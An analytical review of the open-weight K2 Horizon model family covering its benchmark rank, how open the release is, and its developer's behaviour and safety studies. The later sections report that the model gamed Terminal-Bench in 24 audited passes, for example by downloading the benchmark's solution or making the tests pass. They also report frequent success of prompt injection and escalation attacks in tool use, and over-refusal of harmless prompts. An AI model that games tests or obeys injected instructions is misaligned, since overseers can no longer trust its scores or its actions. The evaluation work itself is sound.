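The flagship ranked eighth at best among open-weight models around the time it came out. In August, GLM 5.2, Qwen3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro had all scored 52 or 53 on the version where the flagship scored 47. Four days after the launch, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.8 2.4T all scored at least 40 on version 4.3, while the flagship scored 31 in that series.

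Artificial Analysis placed the flagship "among the leading models" on its October page because the median for large open-weight models was only 18. That group probably includes many older models, so beating its median is much easier than matching current models.

Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a Chinese-language comparison of open-weight models from mid-November, gives these scores on version 5.0.1:

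| Model | Maker | Parameters, total / active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8T / 104B | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552B / 16B | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753B / 40B | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 594B / 17B | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1T / 42B | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | 560B / 25B | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.1T / 52B | 26 |
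| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27B, dense | 20 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | IFM | 375B / 23B | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 501B / 23B | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | 120B / 12B | 14 |

The flagship shares ninth place of eleven, and its true rank is lower because the comparison leaves out several strong models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks large models on a separate scale, the Progress Index, which estimates general ability from all of the organisation's tests. The flagship is not among the twelve entries listed there, which include models from Tencent, StepFun and MiniMax. (Both comparisons predate Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released in December.)

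Two of those twelve entries also weaken the argument that the flagship does well for its size. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion per token, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 180 billion and uses 6 billion. Both are smaller than the flagship by either count. The flagship looked efficient beside the rivals in IFM's launch table, but no longer does beside the best models of its size.

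ApX's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B* still listed the model's score as 18 at the end of November. ApX also ranks the model 151st on the index, but its rankings deserve little weight because it lists K2 Horizon under Moonshot's unrelated Kimi K2.

### What IFM had released at launch and by November

Index scores matter less to researchers who want to know how a model came to behave as it does. For them, the flagship's main attraction is its openness. MBZUAI had announced "weights, code, training data, and methodology" for every model, but on the first day the flagship came with only the final weights.

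A day later, the German site KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026) reported that the card for the 7B described its checkpoints, data and code as already public, while the flagship's card used the future tense. The model cards linked to one dataset for pre-training and another for mid-training. Both links returned HTTP 401, the code a server sends when a visitor lacks permission, and neither dataset was on IFM's public list. KIberblick judged this to be a premature announcement rather than fraud, and advised anyone who needed reproducibility to wait or check for themselves. It wrongly stated that no independent measurements existed, although Artificial Analysis had posted one the day before.

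By 16 November, when IFM published *K2-Horizon*, it had answered most of this criticism:

| Material | Early September | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Public | Public |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Promised | 68 for the flagship, 380 for all six models |
| Training logs | Promised | 8 runs for the flagship, 58 for all six models |
| Pre-training data | Linked but inaccessible | Five datasets, 21.6 TB, for the whole family |
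| Mid-training data | Linked but inaccessible | Pipelines for regenerating it |
| Code | Promised for training | 17 repositories for the whole family |

The largest dataset, at 8.4 TB, contains the generated "behaviour" texts. Web text takes up 5.3 TB, mathematics 4.5 TB, code reasoning 3.3 TB and instruction data 0.2 TB.

The criticism still stands for the mid-training row. IFM's cards linked to a dataset in September, but in November IFM instead offered the means to generate a similar one. Its launch announcement had allowed for this by promising training data "or" data recipes, as KIberblick noted, but MBZUAI's statement had not.

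Files for the flagship kept arriving after that, including the Uno-Plus adapter. Local Model Watch estimates that running the model with the adapter takes about 848 GB of memory. The November list has a build in GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers, for each of the five smaller models but not for the flagship.

### What is still missing, and whether "fully open" is fair

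IFM's five datasets contain the web text it processed and the text it generated, but not the multilingual collection or the source code, which came largely from other publishers. These two categories made up 18% of IFM's starting mix, or about 2.8 trillion tokens at the flagship's scale. Some of the originals, such as FineWeb2-HQ, are easy to find. But anyone who rebuilds the corpus from the original sources has to repeat IFM's filtering and deduplication, and may find that a source has changed.

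For the flagship, the category shares of the first pre-training phase are also missing, so even someone with every file could not reconstruct what the model was trained on in its first seven trillion tokens.

IFM saved about 2,000 checkpoints during pre-training and mid-training. It published 68 in total, including any from post-training. The published checkpoints are at least 250 billion tokens apart on average, which is close enough to see roughly when an ability appeared but too far apart to study individual loss spikes.

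The eight logged runs can't correspond one to one with the flagship's 13 stages, a count that includes each reinforcement-learning expert separately. Either some logs cover several stages or IFM has left some stages out.

The licences impose few limits. The models and four of the datasets are under Apache 2.0. The web dataset, TxT360-v2, is under CC BY 4.0, which also allows commercial use but requires credit. IFM can license its own work on that dataset, but it can't waive the copyright of the people who wrote the underlying web pages, so a company redistributing the text still has to consider their rights.

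The flagship nearly meets the LLM360 definition of fully open, falling short only because of the missing pre-training sources and pipelines. MBZUAI's wording was wrong when it appeared and is now a modest exaggeration. The release is still far more open than those of GLM 5.2 or Inkling.

### Which claims outsiders can rerun

Some checks, such as recounting the parameters and reading the logs, need almost no computing power. A university group with 21.6 TB of disk space could also search the published pre-training data for benchmark questions, including paraphrased ones that IFM's own search would have missed.

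Outsiders could also repeat the experiments behind the data mix. Training a 1.5B model on 59 billion tokens, the largest model size and token count in IFM's small runs, takes about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. A server with eight H200 chips would need two to three days if each chip sustained 300 trillion operations per second. Outsiders would first have to find their own copies of the source code and multilingual text.

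Repeating the launch benchmarks on the full-precision flagship requires a server of the same size, which a company or a well-funded laboratory can rent. An exact repeat also requires OpenAI and Google to keep the closed judge models available.

Outsiders can't fully repeat Artificial Analysis's measurements because some of its tests have private questions or answers. These tests made up 20% of the weight in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. Keeping this material private stops developers from training on it, whereas the public tests IFM used have the serious weakness that developers can train on them. But the public has to trust Artificial Analysis to run the private tests properly. It does publish its agent harness and a small sample of AA-Briefcase, so others can at least see how that test works.

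Agent training is much harder to repeat because it requires running the large teacher models again. Nearly no one could repeat the flagship's pre-training and mid-training. At the same 300 trillion operations per second per chip, one eight-chip server would need about 32 years. The 0.9B is the only K2 Horizon model whose pre-training such a server could repeat in a reasonable time, about four months, but it is a dense model with a different vocabulary and learning-rate schedule. Repeating its pre-training successfully would provide little evidence about whether IFM's account of the flagship is complete.

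## Studies of the model's behaviour: agent habits, reward hacking and safety

*K2-Horizon* reports three studies by IFM of how its models behave. Two cover only the flagship and use its attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line benchmark, to examine how it works through a task. The third is a set of safety tests on all six models, including how they respond to harmful requests. No outside group appears to have repeated any of these studies.

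### How command-line habits changed in training

IFM compared four checkpoints: the end of mid-training, the merged model after reinforcement learning, the end of the first fine-tuning phase and the released model. All four used the Terminus 2 harness, which keeps one terminal session open for the whole task. If a command hangs, the model must either wait or step in. IFM counted an "interrupt loop" when the model tried to interrupt, exit or kill something in at least five turns in a row.

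| Measure | End of mid-training | After merging | Fine-tuning, phase 1 | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 37.8% | 46.1% | – | 70.2% |
| Attempts with an interrupt loop | 12.9% | 11.6% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Turns in loops that exactly repeat the last one | 61.8% | 0.3% | – | – |
| Rejected responses per attempt | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Turns per attempt | 43.6 | – | – | 24.9 |
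| Share of turns spent on checks | 17.4% | – | – | 11.7% |
| Reads as a share of file operations | 42% | – | – | 55% |

Reinforcement learning hardly reduced the number of loops, but it made the repetition inside them less exact. The mid-trained model usually repeated identical commands, while the merged model varied them but stayed stuck. Reasoning inside loops also became less repetitive. IFM measured the share of two-word sequences in each block of reasoning that had already appeared in the previous block. For the mid-trained model, this was 53% inside loops and 19% elsewhere. In 57 attempts, it repeated whole blocks word for word, up to 76 times in a row. After reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning was no more repetitive inside loops than elsewhere.

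Fine-tuning almost eliminated the loops and taught the model to wait. At the end of mid-training, fewer than 5% of the commands it repeated were waits. That share rose to about half in the merged model and nearly all in the released model. IFM attributes the change to the training data. In the Terminus 2 trajectories used for fine-tuning, the agent waits in 70.1% of the turns that follow unchanged terminal output. In the terminal data from the last mid-training stage, it waits in none of the 446 such turns. This difference probably explains the change during fine-tuning, but it can't explain why the merged model had already begun to wait before it was trained on any Terminus 2 trajectories.

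The released model also spends fewer turns on checks, such as running tests. The averages imply about three checks per attempt, down from seven or eight. IFM argues that a model can check less often without checking less carefully, and cites Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which it ran on the same tasks. The two models spent 10.4% and 11.8% of their turns on checks and passed 80.4% and 78.2% of attempts. They averaged 11.4 turns, less than half as many as the flagship. Fable 5.1 has since reached 91.4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*.

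The study covers only one harness, Terminus 2, so it can't separate better problem-solving from familiarity with that harness. Terminus 2 rejects any response it cannot parse. Rejections more than doubled after reinforcement learning, which never trained on the harness's response format, but the pass rate still rose. The model's problem-solving may therefore have improved by more than the score shows. Fine-tuning then removed nearly all the rejections.

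IFM found that long agent training made small models prone to repetitive loops, which fine-tuning did not eliminate at every size. It therefore gave the 3.7B and 7B models, but not the flagship, an extra training stage after fine-tuning, based on examples of their own looping output.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a passing score without doing the task, whether or not that breaks a stated rule. NIST, the US standards agency, can count behaviour as cheating even when the instructions did not explicitly forbid it.

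IFM audited the 500 passing attempts behind the flagship's Terminal-Bench score of 70.2%, following a procedure from Artificial Analysis. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort. For each attempt, it used the full trajectory, task description, reference solution and test output to assess whether the flagship had solved the task by its own reasoning.

Sol flagged 24 of the 500 passes, or 4.8%, on 10 of the 89 tasks:

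| What the model did | Passes |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the task's setup files | 8 |
| Copied a fix from the public project behind the task | 5 |
| Used correct results left visible in the files provided | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
| Made the tests pass without solving the task | 2 |

In 22 of the 24 cases, the model found help it wasn't meant to have. It interfered with the tests or exploited a flaw in them only twice. All five copied fixes came from the same task.

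Sol flagged all four passing attempts that contain the word "jackpot". In one, the model had accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, found the solution on GitHub and used it to complete the recovery. In all four, the model carried out the required procedure itself but succeeded only because of the leaked information.

Other models also notice that they are taking a test. Snorkel AI (2026) found signs of this in 49.0% of Claude Fable 5's attempts at a coding benchmark, 16.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's, 6.0% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 2.0% of GPT-5.5's. The signs tended to appear alongside a search for an existing solution. IFM did not measure how often the flagship shows these signs.

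Counting the 24 flagged passes as failures lowers the flagship's score from 70.2% to 66.9%. IFM reports the lower figure in its audit but keeps 70.2% in its main comparison table. At 66.9%, the flagship would still rank second among the five open-weight models in that table, but its lead over MiniMax-M3 would shrink from 5.0 points to 1.7. IFM did not audit the rivals' attempts, so the fully corrected ranking is unknown.

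The true figure could be somewhat higher than 66.9%, because the model might have solved some of the 24 without a shortcut, or somewhat lower, because Sol may have missed other cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared language-model judges with human reviewers and other methods, and found them highly effective in clear cases. But it used self-contained programming problems, where a shortcut may be easier to recognize than in a long terminal session. IFM doesn't report having people check Sol's verdicts.

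The 4.8% rate is far below the 63% that Jain found for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, but the two benchmarks offer different opportunities to look up solutions. The low rate may also partly reflect limited ability. NIST cites experiments with impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which more capable models generally cheated more.

IFM published no such audit for the flagship's other agentic and coding benchmarks, or for any of the smaller models. It blocked network access while the model worked on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, and reports scores on that benchmark only for the 7B (72.4%) and the 3.7B (65.6%).

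### Harmful and harmless requests in chat

The chat safety tests have 88 tasks from 65 published datasets, with up to 200 prompts per task and 16,458 in total. They cover requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), privacy, bias, truthfulness and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. IFM tested all six K2 Horizon models, K2-V2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the final answers but not the reasoning before them. It first identified any harmful content in the answer and then compared it with the request, so that a disclaimer at the start could not make a harmful answer look safe.

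The flagship and K2-V2 have the same overall average but different strengths. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Area | K2 Horizon 375B | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 82.8 | 91.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 80.0 | 63.7 |

The flagship is much more likely than the other model to answer harmless questions, but jailbreaks succeed against it more than twice as often. IFM warns that neither model's average makes it the "safer" one. The warning is right because the average gives equal weight to wrongly refused questions and harmful answers, which few users would consider equally bad.

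The flagship scored 97.6 on plain requests for harmful content, ahead of both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In multi-turn conversations it scored 97.0, just behind Kimi K3's 97.5. It also trailed Kimi K3 on bias, on cybersecurity and privacy, and on answering harmless requests, but beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash overall. Those two models were also its main teachers in fine-tuning, so some of its refusal behaviour may come from them.

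The flagship did worse on some safety tests than its averages suggest. It declined about half the prompts in OR-Bench Hard-1k and FalseReject, two sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. It also failed about a quarter of the prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and 26% to 30% of the prompts in tests of prompt injection, secret-keeping and certain kinds of jailbreak.

Scores for refusing plainly harmful requests fell only gradually as the models got smaller, to 87.3 for the 0.9B. The 36B-A4B averaged 89.5 overall and the 32B 88.5. IFM found the same weak spots in models of every size, so it attributes them to the training recipe and thinks one set of fixes could help the whole family. The smallest models also had trouble recognizing physical hazards, sticking to facts and not simply agreeing with the user.

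**Questions about the United Arab Emirates.** IFM reports four regional tests separately, with 200 prompts each. One tests whether a model refuses harmful requests about Emirati organizations and people, including government bodies and members of the royal families. The flagship refused 99.5%, compared with 96.0% for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a difference of seven prompts. IFM suggests that the other two lacked the regional context needed to identify the harm. Readers would need to examine those prompts to judge whether they involve real harm or only political sensitivity, particularly because IFM is part of a university in Abu Dhabi.

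Another regional test uses leading questions on controversial subjects, and the ideal response is a balanced answer. The flagship declined 12% of the questions and answered 71% with full neutrality. K2-V2 got a higher neutrality score, but it declined 29.5% of the questions, and refusals count as neutral by default. The flagship came second to Kimi K3 on the remaining two tests, which measure knowledge of Emirati public figures and leadership.

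IFM considers its chat scores optimistic because it sent each prompt once and no attacker adapted to the model's replies. Many of the prompts have also been public for years. The flagship scored 100 on AdvBench, a prompt set from 2023, which is good evidence that it handles familiar requests but weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

### Harmful tasks with tools

The flagship did considerably worse when it had tools. IFM gave it, GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 311 tasks involving a web browser, code, files or other tools, in isolated environments. All four models used the same harness, OpenCode, and tried each task once. The harmful tasks come in three kinds:

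- **Direct requests**, in which the user openly asks for something harmful.
- **Indirect prompt injection**, in which the user's request is harmless but a web page, file or tool result contains hostile instructions.
- **Multi-round escalation**, in which a series of plausible requests gradually leads to harm.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged every task except the multi-round ones, which people reviewed. It rated the harm on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 means partly usable help and 3 means substantial or complete help. IFM's headline figure is the share of attempts rated below 2. The first four rows here show the share rated 2 or higher, in which the attacker got usable help.

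| Result | Tasks | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable help, direct requests | 194 | 34.0% | 22.7% | 25.3% | 34.5% |
| Usable help, prompt injection | 40 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Usable help, multi-round | 20 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Usable help, all harmful tasks | 254 | 41.7% | 28.4% | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Full refusal, all harmful tasks | 254 | 46.9% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 49.6% |
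| Harmless tasks completed | 57 | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 57 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

IFM also defines an attack success rate that counts both usable help and unsafe actions the model completed, so it can't be lower than the shares of usable help above.

The flagship is about as safe as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and clearly less safe than GLM 5.2, with an overall gap of 13.3 points, about three times its standard error. The 7.1-point gap to Kimi K3 is less certain. IFM warns against ranking the models on multi-round tasks, because the results depended little on which model it tested.

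The prompt injection results are the most worrying for a business that wants agents to read e-mail or browse the web, because the user in these tasks has done nothing wrong. The flagship fully refused the hostile instructions in only one of 40 tasks and gave substantial or complete help in 22. Its exact rank is uncertain with so few tasks, but even GLM 5.2 gave usable help in 18.

Refusal rates also varied widely with the kind of task. For general malicious use, the flagship refused 84.3% of direct requests, almost as many as GLM 5.2. It refused only 30.0% of malicious tasks involving files, while GLM 5.2 refused 85.0%. It refused 23.1% of tasks that involved running malicious code, and the other models did about as badly. IFM calls this "shallow safety", meaning that the model reacts more to the vocabulary of an attack than to what an action would do or whether anyone has authorized it.

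GLM 5.2's results suggest that a model can be safer without refusing more legitimate work. It wrongly refused only one of the 57 harmless tasks. The flagship refused none, but these were ordinary jobs, whereas IFM chose its chat prompts because they look dangerous. Even for ordinary jobs, zero refusals in 57 attempts are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 5%.

A larger K2 Horizon model isn't necessarily a safer agent. The 32B stopped short of usable help on 59.1% of harmful tasks, compared with 58.3% for the flagship. But the 32B completed only 66.7% of the harmless tasks, so IFM thinks some of its apparent safety is a lack of ability. The same may be true of the 0.9B, which did very well on harmful browser tasks but poorly almost everywhere else.

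### IFM's advice and the limits of safeguards

IFM concludes that the flagship, the 32B and the 36B-A4B appear suitable for chat if customers test them for the intended use and add outside safeguards. For agentic work, IFM supports only limited use, with a person approving important actions and tight restrictions on files and code. It says the results do not support unattended use of a model of any size, especially when the agent reads untrusted content.

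This is candid advice about a model whose main selling point is agentic work, but it came more than ten weeks after the weights were released. IFM's launch card for the FP8 version promotes "frontier-class agentic performance" and contains no safety results. Its best practices cover sampling and server settings but not supervision.

The recommended safeguards also protect only customers who choose to use them. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without a filter or a human supervisor. Further training can also weaken the model's refusals, even when that isn't its purpose. The licence allows anyone to modify the weights, and IFM has released its training code. IFM has also published checkpoints from before the model finished post-training, but it reports no safety tests of them. Nor does it report any test of how well the released model's refusals survive retraining. The safety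 scores therefore apply only to the flagship as IFM released it.

Openness also helps researchers fix safety problems. They can test the published checkpoints to find out when the model learned to refuse harmful requests in words but not in actions. Because weaknesses are similar across the family, they could try a fix on a small model first. But IFM can't recall or update copies that people have already downloaded.

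IFM did not test whether the flagship could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, nor did it test for deception or persuasion. If refusals can be removed from a model with public weights, leaving these abilities untested is a more serious gap than a few points on a refusal test. This release may still add little risk, since more capable open-weight models were already available, but IFM has published no measurements that would settle the question.
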